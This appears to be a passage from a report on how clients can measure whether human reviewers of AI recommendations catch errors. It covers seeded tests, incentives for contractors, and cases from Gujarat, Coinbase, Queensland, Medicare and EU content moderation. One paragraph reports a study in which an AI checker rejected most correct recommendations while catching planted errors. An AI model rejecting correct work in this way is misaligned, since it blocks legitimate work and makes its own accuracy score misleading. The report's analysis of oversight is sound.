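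One reason may be that the fakes are sometimes easy to recognise. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 seeded images from their own airport. Judging by their ratings, 34 per cent of such images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. The same could happen at the bank if every seeded payment came from an account opened last month. The client should also choose and insert the seeded cases itself, because a contractor that knows which cases are seeded could give them to its best people. The client then has to remove them before any money moves.

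Feedback can mislead reviewers too. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. Seeding also makes errors more frequent, which helps reviewers notice them, so reviewers may do worse after the client stops seeding them.

Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. That interval is roughly the range of true catch rates compatible with the result. A second team that caught 44 of 50 might be no better. If reviewers catch 400 of 500, the interval narrows to about 76 to 83 per cent.

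Judging individuals takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. When the average screener found fewer than 90 per cent of the seeded images, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect a particular person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average over a half-year. As scores rose, the differences between screeners shrank and the test became less reliable. In the last half-year, 0.8 required 324 images, and 82 per cent of screeners hadn't seen that many. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had just got to know the images.

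If a client seeds only errors, a reviewer who rejects everything will catch them all. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with five AI models that were asked to check another AI's restaurant recommendations. Together, the models caught over 99 per cent of the planted errors. But one of them also rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96 per cent as the other AI's account of its work became more detailed. People might react differently to such accounts, but that model would get full marks on a test made up only of errors. The client therefore needs to include cases that it knows the AI got right, and count how many the reviewers reject.

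Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than the model's own. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on errors seeded independently of the model. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of the model's own errors but only 20 per cent of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test greatly overstates how well they catch the model's errors. To calculate the ratio, the client needs a collection of real errors, which it has to find some other way.

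### Second opinions

Blind second review is one way to find real errors. Another reviewer decides a random sample of closed cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and the client investigates every disagreement. The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer accepted the AI's recommendation, because a client that rechecks only overrides will never find an error its reviewers missed.

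Rechecking a sample of approvals can distinguish queue A from queue B. About 1.8 per cent of the approved recommendations in queue A are wrong, against 0.2 per cent in queue B. A perfect second reviewer who checked 300 approvals from each would find about five errors in queue A and probably none or one in queue B. A sample of 300 with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1 per cent.

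Real second reviewers also make mistakes. One who disagreed with 2 per cent of correct approvals would wrongly report about six errors in each sample, more than the number of real ones. Somebody with better evidence has to settle the disagreements, perhaps by phoning the customer. Both reviewers can also make the same mistake. If the second reviewer sees the same screen as the man in Manila, she will probably block the plumber's payment too, and the bank will record that its reviewers agreed.

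Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of good work, and hardly any evidence when nearly all decisions are approvals. Two people who each approve 99.7 per cent of cases at random, without reading them, will agree 99.4 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero for this pair. But kappa can't correct for reviewers who make the same mistake for the same reason.

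*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives an example of agreement without correctness among AI classifiers. Eight set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics, and human coders had already sorted the same questions. On 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight chose the same topic and the human coders had chosen a different one. Yorke acknowledges that the human coders could have been wrong in some of these cases, but the set-ups all used the same model, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence that they were right. Reviewers with the same training and instructions may likewise agree for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right.

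### Time and appeals

Time per case is easy to record, but it is better at exposing rubber-stamping than at ruling it out. If a file takes thirty seconds to read, a reviewer who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it. But a reviewer who takes five minutes may have spent four of them on something else, and one who knows that the contractor checks for a minimum time can wait before clicking. Averages can also hide rubber-stamping. Nine approvals of two seconds each and one of five minutes average about 32 seconds, which is more than the time needed to read a file.

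A better record would show which evidence the reviewer opened. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The paper stresses that this is not direct evidence about people, but a person who never opens the account history can't find an error that only the account history reveals. Opening the history doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, and reviewers who know that the software counts clicks can open it only to register the click.

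Clients can also record how often reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Ghanem recommends this as a sign of independent review. But *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring an independent assessment didn't make human oversight more effective. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunctioning system. A complete set of first judgements shows that reviewers followed the procedure, but the client still has to measure whether they catch more errors.

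Successful appeals also provide real errors, but they are a poor measure of the total number of errors because most people may never appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly blocks 200 of 10,000 payments, 20 of those customers appeal and 18 of them win. The bank could report that it reversed 90 per cent of appeals or 0.18 per cent of decisions, but neither figure would show that another 180 customers had payments wrongly blocked and never appealed. The bank could also reduce reversals by making appeals harder.

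A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless either. The plumber won because she sent an invoice that he had never seen. Appeals can show the bank where a reviewer missed an error by the AI, but not where a reviewer wrongly overrode the AI, because a fraudster whose payment is wrongly released has no reason to appeal.

### Accuracy scores

Contractors often report an accuracy score instead of any of these figures. The client's auditors typically make new decisions on a sample of cases, and the score is the share of the reviewers' decisions that match theirs. It therefore measures accuracy only to the extent that the auditors are right, and they may work from the same rules and incomplete evidence as the reviewers.

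Suppose the reviewer in Manila had guessed correctly that the plumber was paying a real supplier, and had released her money. An auditor who applied the rule about documentary evidence would have marked that decision as an error, and would have marked his actual decision to block the payment as correct. A reviewer who wants a good score has to predict the auditor's decision, which usually means following the rule even when he thinks the result is wrong. If the auditors can see the AI's recommendation, they too may lean towards it, and reviewers who approve everything the AI recommends will score even better.

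Reviewers who rubber-stamp score well even when auditors make no mistakes. In queue A, a reviewer who approved all 10,000 recommendations without reading them would be right 98 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer who caught half of the errors and made no false overrides would be right 99 per cent of the time. Both would pass if the contract required 95 per cent. In a sample of 100 cases, their scores would differ by about one case.

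Leaving out cases can also raise the score. Contractors may be able to dispute an auditor's mark, and the client may exclude disputed cases from the calculation. When Yorke made a similar exclusion, keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although none of its answers had changed. Disputed cases are likely to be the hard ones, where the client most needs to know whether its reviewers can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

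## What changes when a contractor does the review?

The bank pays its contractor in Manila for each case the reviewers close and requires them to match its auditors' decisions on 95 per cent of a sample. The reviewers of queue A could reach that score without opening a file. The bank would like them to open the files anyway, but it can't watch them and has found no contract wording it could enforce. The contractor therefore has to decide how much to spend on careful reading that earns it nothing extra.

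### Paying by the case

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in a 1991 paper about workers who divide their time between tasks an employer can measure easily and tasks it can't. If the employer pays more for the tasks it can measure, workers do more of those and less of the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus, even when the bonus improves the work it rewards.

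A client can easily count the cases a contractor closes but can't easily tell how carefully the reviewers read them. Suppose the contractor pays reviewers $0.10 a case. Approving a recommendation takes 20 seconds, while rejecting one takes 120 because the reviewer has to find evidence and write a reason. A reviewer would then earn $18 for an hour of approvals and $3 for an hour of rejections.

Few reviewers would spend a whole hour on rejections, since most recommendations are correct. Here is what reviewers with different habits would earn if 2 per cent of the recommendations in their queue were wrong and reading a case properly took 60 seconds.

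| What the reviewer does | Average time per case | Cases per hour | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything after a glance | 20 seconds | 180 | $18.00 |
| Spots the wrong 2% at a glance and rejects them | 22 seconds | 164 | $16.36 |
| Reads everything and rejects the wrong 2% | 61 seconds | 59 | $5.88 |

A contractor loses little income by rejecting the wrong recommendations, because there are few of them, but loses most of their income by properly reading the 98 per cent that turn out to be correct.

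Paying more for rejections doesn't solve this. The bank would have to pay $0.60 per rejection to match the per-minute pay for approvals, but a reviewer who rejected cases after a 20-second glance would then make $108 an hour. The bank could instead pay a bonus for each seeded error a reviewer catches. If the two wrong recommendations in every 100 were both seeded, the bonus would have to be $10.30, or 103 times the price of a case, to bring the careful reader up to $18 an hour. The bank would also have to deduct pay for false overrides, since a reviewer could otherwise collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

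Paying reviewers by the hour removes their reason to rush, but the contractor still has one if the bank pays it by the case. At $0.10 a case, an hour of careful reading brings in $5.88 and an hour of clicking through cases brings in $18, so the contractor has a good reason to set a quota. Employers can set quotas for their own staff too, as the Australian government did in the Robodebt scheme.

Outsourcing adds another incentive, which Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed in a 1997 paper on whether governments should run their own prisons. No contract can specify everything that matters about a service. A private operator keeps the money it saves, while a public manager keeps little of it, so the operator has a stronger reason to cut costs even where this makes the service worse, as long as it doesn't breach the contract. A prison operator might hire less qualified guards.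 The bank's contractor might halve the training for new reviewers and still reach 95 per cent accuracy.

The same argument also gives a reason to outsource, because a private operator also gains more from finding a better way to do the work. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought outsourcing was a good choice when improvements matter a lot and when the contract, or competition between suppliers, can prevent harmful cuts. How well outsourcing works for AI review therefore depends heavily on what the client can measure.

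### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the western Indian state of Gujarat shows how much a contract's terms can change what reviewers report. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year and sends emission readings to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules are strict on paper. The regulator can bar an auditor who files inaccurate reports, and no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

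*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator to test different terms. In two industrial regions, it covered all 473 plants that had to hire an audit firm of this kind. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random to have new terms in 2009 and 2010, while the others hired auditors as before.

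Under the new terms, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

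The researchers also ordered re-checks at some of the plants under the old terms, without telling the auditors. These found 55.7 per cent of readings within the legal limits, 28.8 percentage points lower than the share the auditors had reported. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants complied, whereas the re-checks found about 41 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

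The new terms reduced these false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or 81 per cent. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more truthful reports.

The new terms changed how individual firms reported, so their effect wasn't simply due to attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm and found that firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so more often when it was in their interest.

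The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They combined them because an auditor who receives a higher fee without any re-checks can keep the money and also accept a bribe. Re-checks, in turn, do less good if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in work. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy pay itself helped, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

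None of these auditors were checking an AI, and many of their clients wanted a false result. A bank that loses customers when it blocks genuine payments has more reason to want accurate reviews than a factory that wants to hide its emissions. But a client that buys review only to prove that a person was involved is closer to the factory, because it gains little when a reviewer disagrees with the model. The experiment also suggests that reviewers can approve nearly everything without automation bias, since the auditors had no machine to defer to.

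The regulator could have suspected bad audits from the price alone. Plants under the old terms reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000. The bank can check its contractor's price the same way. If the contractor charges $0.10 a case and each case takes 60 seconds to read, a reviewer brings in at most $6 an hour. If that can't cover the reviewer's wages, desk and manager, the contractor's reviewers are probably not reading the files.

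### Coinbase's backlog

Contractors for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase checked the output of software. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of January 2023, a settlement that sets out the regulator's findings, describes software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look suspicious, but it doesn't mention AI. Coinbase hired at least 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the rest of its backlog of alerts.

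In April 2022 Coinbase told the regulator that the backlog was gone. Its quality team had found serious problems with some of the work in March, and in May Coinbase hired an audit firm to check three of the contractors. These three, apparently firms rather than individuals, had cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts the audit firm sampled failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96 per cent of 186 sampled alerts of one kind, and Coinbase decided to re-review all of that contractor's roughly 11,000 alerts. It later did the same with about 41,000 alerts from another contractor, which had failed on 73 per cent of a sample.

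These failure rates don't describe all the contractors, because Coinbase had the audit firm check only those whose work had already caused concern. A failed quality check also doesn't always mean a wrong decision, since a reviewer may fail for closing a harmless alert without recording why. But a client has no reason to rely on a contractor's decisions when the failure rate is 96 per cent, however many of those decisions were right.

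The New York State Department of Financial Services found that several ordinary controls were missing. Coinbase's training in January and February 2022 was inadequate for so many new people, and nobody adequately tracked who attended. Coinbase relied on the same firms to do the reviews and to supervise them. The contractors were supposed to check their own work against standards Coinbase had given them, but they didn't always do so. For the first few months, Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks, so it had little way of knowing whether the reviews or the checks took place.

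Automation bias probably doesn't explain these failures. The software had marked the transactions as suspicious, and clearing an alert presumably meant, in most cases, closing it without further action. A reviewer who did that without looking properly was dismissing the software's warning rather than following it. The reviewer in Manila who approves every block does follow the software, but both reviewers give the answer that finishes the case soonest. Time pressure and pay per case can therefore lead to too many overrides or too few, depending on which answer takes less work.

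An alert that a contractor wrongly clears can also be more dangerous than one still waiting for review. Everybody could see that the alerts in Coinbase's backlog needed attention, but once contractors cleared them, they disappeared from the queue and Coinbase reported the problem as solved. The regulator learned about the quality problems only in July, about four months after Coinbase's own team found them.

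The case still doesn't prove that employees would have done better. The regulator found that when Coinbase's own analysts looked into high-risk customers, they often asked for the bare minimum of documents and reviewed them only cursorily. That was a different task, and the regulator gave no failure rate for it. Coinbase also hired its contractors in a hurry, trained them poorly and gave them a huge backlog, so employees hired under the same conditions might have made many of the same mistakes.

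### Queensland's traffic cameras

In Queensland's phone and seatbelt programme, the outside firm that supplies the AI also does the first human review, but officers of the Queensland Revenue Office then look at every case that could lead to a fine. The Queensland Audit Office reported this for 2024.

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share that went on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
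| Reviews by the outside firm | 2.7 million | 5.1% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines, including those later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

The percentages are approximate, partly because the AI can assess the same photograph for more than one offence, but the firm's reviewers clearly rejected most of what the AI flagged, about 95 per cent. The AI still sends them many photographs that show no offence. The Audit Office sees an advantage in this, because people can check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. Reviewers who see mistakes all day are also unlikely to form a habit of agreeing with the AI.

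These figures give a catch rate for the AI's false flags only if we assume that the Revenue Office was always right and that the outside firm never threw out a real offence. On those assumptions, the AI wrongly flagged about 2,586,000 photographs, and the firm caught all but 23,000 of them, or 99.1 per cent. The second assumption most needs testing. Only about one flagged photograph in 20 went any further, so real offences were fairly rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. The table would look the same if the firm's staff had thrown out 50,000 real offences. The first assumption is also doubtful, because officers may drop a case for reasons unrelated to the firm's judgement.

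The audit wasn't designed to settle this. The Auditor-General told Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) that the audit examined risk assessments and the state's understanding of how it uses AI, but not the AI's code. The Queensland Audit Office describes weekly audits by the transport department and quarterly meetings with the firm, but gives no error rate for the firm's reviewers or the state's officers. The weekly audits test whether the AI's results agree with human assessments, so they could show that the AI is getting worse, but not necessarily whether the human assessments are any good. The Audit Office also doesn't separate the fines the state later withdrew from the rest.

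The lack of figures on human accuracy goes back several years. The Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), by the consultancy IIS Partners, found that the accuracy of decisions had not yet been a primary focus of the programme. The outside firm kept detailed logs of its first review, but the department had asked to see them only irregularly. IIS Partners recommended that the department receive the logs routinely and study the accuracy of its final reviewers over time. In neighbouring New South Wales, which had a similar programme, the rate of reported errors had fallen from 4 per cent to below 1 per cent. That rate depends partly on drivers contesting their fines, so, like any count of successful appeals, it can miss errors that nobody contests.

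The comparison with Coinbase is still useful because Queensland's second review covers the mistakes that would hurt drivers. If a reviewer at the outside firm mistakes a wallet for a phone, two people at the Revenue Office look at the photograph before the state issues a fine. Nobody at the Revenue Office sees the photographs the firm rejects, so an offence the firm misses will usually go unpunished. Coinbase most needed to avoid missing criminals, so it needed a second review of the alerts its contractors had closed, but at first it had no proper system for this.

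The arrangement creates a conflict of interest that can't be detected from the numbers. The firm that supplies the AI also employs the first people to check it, and its contract includes accuracy targets for the AI. Staff who reject a flag are recording a fault in their employer's product. The department's weekly audits reduce this conflict, provided the people who carry them out don't work for the firm.

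### Medicare's WISeR model

The US government pays some contractors according to what they refuse. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies decide whether certain treatments meet the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The model started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run until the end of 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In its call for applicants, CMS estimated that wasteful care makes up 25 per cent of all healthcare spending.

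A doctor or supplier can ask for approval before providing a treatment, and the company's software helps process the request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the treatment doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. If the doctor or supplier doesn't ask in advance, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The company supplies these clinicians, and it can earn a payment for each request or claim it refuses but not for those it approves. CMS calculates the payment from the average cost of the treatment or from the spending that the refusal avoids.

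In WISeR, the contractor receives part of what the government saves, so the clinicians checking recommendations work for an employer that makes money when they agree with a refusal. An insurer's own doctors can face similar pressure, as the allegations against Cigna suggest, because the insurer saves money when it refuses a claim.

CMS rejects the idea that this encourages wrongful refusals. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes the companies' incentive is to make the right decision the first time and to explain it clearly and promptly. Several terms in the contract support this view. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, but the company gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment and has to cover the cost of handling every resubmission. Doctors can also ask to discuss the case with another clinician. If a refusal is overturned on resubmission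 or appeal, the company loses the payment. CMS also audits decisions, reduces payments to companies that are inaccurate or slow, and can end a company's participation.

A company can still profit from wrong refusals even if it loses its payment when one is overturned on appeal. If a refusal earns the company $200, an approval earns nothing, and doctors or patients overturn four in ten wrong refusals, then each wrong refusal earns $120 on average, before the cost of the clinician's time and any resubmissions. The company would break even only if those costs came to $120 or if people overturned more of its wrong refusals.

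The reduction for inaccuracy could change the result because it can affect the payments for all of a company's refusals. A company paid $200 for each of 10,000 refusals would receive $2 million. A 1 per cent cut would reduce that by $20,000, which is what the company would earn on average from about 167 wrong refusals. Whether the penalty deters companies depends on how many wrong refusals CMS's auditors find and how much CMS cuts payments as a result.

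Two features of WISeR resemble the reforms in Gujarat. Each company covers a region, so doctors can't choose a lenient one, and the government audits the companies' decisions. But the auditors in Gujarat received the same fee whether a plant passed or failed, and later earned more only for being accurate. A WISeR company's pay depends on both its accuracy and whether it refuses requests.

The evidence from the first year is thin. EFF, a US digital rights group, writes that within months of the launch, medical providers reported improper refusals and long delays that left patients waiting in pain. EFF argues that the payment system gives companies a reason to deny care, and it has requested government records on the accuracy of their technology and on any audits. The complaints deserve attention, but they don't show what share of refusals were wrong, and they come from providers, who lose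 income when a company refuses their requests. Testing CMS's defence requires knowing how many refusals each company made, how many a person overturned and how many the auditors found mistaken.

*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF that InsuranceNewsNet republished, suggests that the financial effect is also likely to be modest in the first year. The treatments concerned account for a small share of the relevant Medicare spending, and relatively few patients use them. A wrong refusal could still harm those patients, so modest savings are little evidence of how good the reviews are.

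### What contractors can offer

Contractors can supply skills that a client needs only occasionally. In Gujarat, each audit team has four members, with qualifications in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. They spend about three days a year at each plant, so a textile factory would have little reason to employ them. A small bank might see one case of invoice fraud a month, while a contractor that works for 30 such banks would see about one a day. Its reviewers can learn to recognize these frauds, as long as the contractor shares that knowledge among its teams instead of keeping a separate team for each client.

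Contractors can also provide people quickly. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level, and waiting to recruit and train permanent employees would also have done harm. Coinbase reported some suspicious activity to the authorities more than six months after first learning of it. Its mistake was to add reviewers much faster than it added training and checks, and contractors made that easier because they could supply so many people at once.

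The strongest argument for contractors may be that a client can tie their pay to the quality of their work. In Gujarat's second year, the lowest fee for auditors was a third below the highest, and an employer would find it hard to cut somebody's wages by that much after a poor year. CMS can demand a plan for improvement, withhold payment or remove a company from WISeR. The bank could pay its contractor by the hour, add a bonus for catching seeded errors and deduct money for false overrides. It could also divide the queue between two contractors and give more work to the better one.

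These terms work only if the client measures quality itself, which Coinbase at first failed to do. A contractor that reports its own catch rate has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the factory it audits. Content moderation contracts, which often combine accuracy and speed targets, raise the same problem on a larger scale.

None of these cases compares a contractor's reviewers with a client's own staff on the same AI recommendations. Coinbase checked the contractors it already distrusted. In Queensland, the outside firm and the Revenue Office work on different stages, so the officers see only what the firm has passed on. The Gujarat experiment came closest to separating the effect of incentives from the effect of who does the work, because the same firms worked under two sets of terms, but all of those firms were contractors.

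The bank could run a fair comparison on its own payments. It would need to assign held payments at random to its own staff and the contractor's, and give both teams the same screen, instructions, time per case and seeded errors. The contractor's team would also have to work in Leeds, so that only the employer differed. If one team caught 60 per cent of seeded errors and the other 50 per cent, the bank would need about 390 seeded errors per team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The bank should also choose the contractor's reviewers itself, because the contractor might otherwise send its best people just for the trial.

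## How does contract review work at online platforms and AI companies?

Online platforms use human review on a much larger scale than any bank, and they publish more about it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a post must explain why to the person who posted it and send a record of the decision to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million such records from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025. Software made many of those decisions alone, and moderators, many of whom work for contractors, helped make the rest.

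### One post, from flag to audit

In a hypothetical case, a football supporter in Malta comments in Maltese under a photograph of a rival team's striker that her side will slaughter him on Saturday. The platform's software gives the comment a score of 0.83 for threats of violence. The software automatically removes comments that score above 0.95 and ignores those below 0.60, so it puts this one in a queue for a moderator who works for a contractor.

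The moderator opens the comment in the platform's own tool. He sees the text, a machine translation, the photograph and the rule the comment may have broken. He can leave the comment up, remove it or escalate it, and the platform expects him to average 45 seconds per decision. An auditor scores a sample of his cases the following week.

The tool doesn't show him the account's full history, which is six years of posts about football and nothing else. He can't ask the supporter what she meant. He also can't change the rule, which treats any stated intention to kill a named person as a threat. He may tell his team leader that the rule makes no sense for sport, and the team leader may pass this on to the platform, but he still has to apply the current rule to today's queue.

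Those thresholds and times are invented, but real clients control the work this closely. Ahmad writes that Meta extensively controlled the work of Cognizant's moderators through its own work software and automated management. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Sama, an outsourcing firm whose staff in Nairobi worked on Meta's AI products. A worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Sama's software recorded her attendance, while Meta's recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks. Grace prepared training data rather than judging posts, but she also worked in Meta's software. A contractor in this position can hire better people and train them longer, but it can't add the missing account history to the screen.

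### Language, time and rules

The moderator removes the supporter's comment. He may have relied on the translation because he doesn't read Maltese. He may read Maltese well but have been too rushed to notice that the man in the photograph was a footballer. Or he may have understood the joke but removed the comment anyway because the rule has no exception for jokes. Auditors who apply the same rule would never mark that last decision as an error.

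To separate these causes, the platform could, for example, collect 200 comments that moderators wrongly removed and have four new groups of moderators decide each one again.

| Who decides again | Time allowed | Wrong removals corrected, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators like the original ones | 45 seconds | 20 |
| Moderators like the original ones | No limit | 50 |
| Fluent speakers | 45 seconds | 90 |
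| Fluent speakers | No limit | 130 |

The first group is needed because some decisions would change on a second look even under the same conditions. Compared with that group, extra time corrects 30 more removals, fluency corrects 70 more, and both together correct 110 more. Even fluent speakers with no time limit still get 70 wrong, perhaps because of the rule or because the screen lacks something they need. A platform with these results would gain more from hiring Maltese speakers than from relaxing its time target, and it would also need to rewrite the rule.

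Evidence on the three causes is patchier. On language, Meta asked the consultancy BSR to examine how it had handled posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect. Hiring more Arabic speakers wouldn't fix that unless the software also sent them posts in dialects they understood.

The best-known faulty rule also involves Arabic. Meta used to remove posts that called anyone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed". The word is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents and civilians killed in war. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, called for an end to the blanket ban because the word has several meanings. Under the ban, a moderator fluent in Arabic could have recognised a neutral news report and still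 had to remove it.

Time pressure is the hardest of the three for outsiders to study because the public data do not include how long moderators spend on each decision.

Platforms publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, and some languages have had none. Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok had cut the number of English, French and German moderators while adding moderators who weren't assigned to any language. Moderators without an assigned language can judge a video of a beating, but they would have to rely on a translation of a supporter's comment on it.

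The gaps are wider outside the EU's main languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that languages of the Global South received on average 55 per cent of the moderation workforce allocated to English on YouTube, but only 7.5 per cent on Twitter/X. Languages without moderators on Twitter/X made up an average of 31 per cent of tweets in countries where they are official. Greek, Czech and Romanian had an interface but no dedicated moderators.

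A count of moderators is a weak measure of how well a platform handles a language. One person may count towards several languages, and a platform with only one Maltese-speaking moderator has no Maltese coverage when that person isn't working. The counts can also be wrong. Trujillo and colleagues found that X's report for late 2025 listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

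### What the EU reports measure

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their DSA reports, and the first of these reports appeared in February 2026. Platforms must report the error rates of their automated systems but not those of their moderators, so the public can't tell how often a contractor's staff correct the software's decisions or make them worse.

The figures for the software are hard to interpret too. Trujillo and colleagues collected three of them for each platform. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flagged. If all three come from the same test, they also reveal what share of the posts in that test broke the rules:

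1 − accuracy = share × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of this table applies that formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
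| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

YouTube's software missed nearly every rule-breaking post in its test, yet it was right 98.9 per cent of the time. Software that never flagged anything would have scored about the same, because only about 1 per cent of the posts broke the rules. Facebook's software missed almost half the rule-breaking posts, but its accuracy rounds to 100 per cent. TikTok's figures imply a very different test, in which almost every post broke the rules, so nobody can use this table to rank the platforms.

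Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88 per cent. Snapchat may have averaged results from several countries or systems, in which case the figures need not be consistent with each other.

The template also requires results for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could show where fluent moderators are most needed to supplement the software. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. A figure for Belgium, for example, can't show whether the software does worse in Dutch than in French. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

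Outsiders can't reliably count the decisions that involved people. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automation, but neither marked any record in the public database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, even though it acted on nearly all of the posts on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Pinterest labelled 99 per cent of its decisions "partially automated" in the database, while its own report described very high levels of full automation. A partially automated decision might involve a moderator who studied the post for five minutes or one who clicked "remove" without reading it.

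The totals also conflict. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that began with a user's notice of illegal content, but the database contains 1.76 million. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, but the database shows about 170,000. Until the platforms reconcile these figures, a change from one half-year to the next could reflect better moderation or a different way of counting.

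Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* separately reports that about one in ten of the company's removals worldwide was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* instead highlights that less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted was removed incorrectly. Both figures can be true. If a platform removes 1 per cent of all posts and a tenth of those removals are mistakes, it has wrongly removed 0.1 per cent of all posts. The first figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed. Neither figure shows how many of the mistakes a moderator approved.

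### Appeals outside the platform

Since the DSA took effect, users in the EU have been able to take a dispute to an independent body. Davies (2026) reported for Euronews that one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Davies describes the platforms as systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies, a conclusion based on about 1,400 cases, 70 per cent of which went against the platforms.

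The result shows that the platforms' own procedures left many mistakes uncorrected, including some that users had probably already complained about. It doesn't mean that platforms get 70 per cent of hate speech decisions wrong, because people rarely go to an outside body over a decision they think was correct, and 1,400 cases are few compared with the hundreds of millions of decisions that platforms make.

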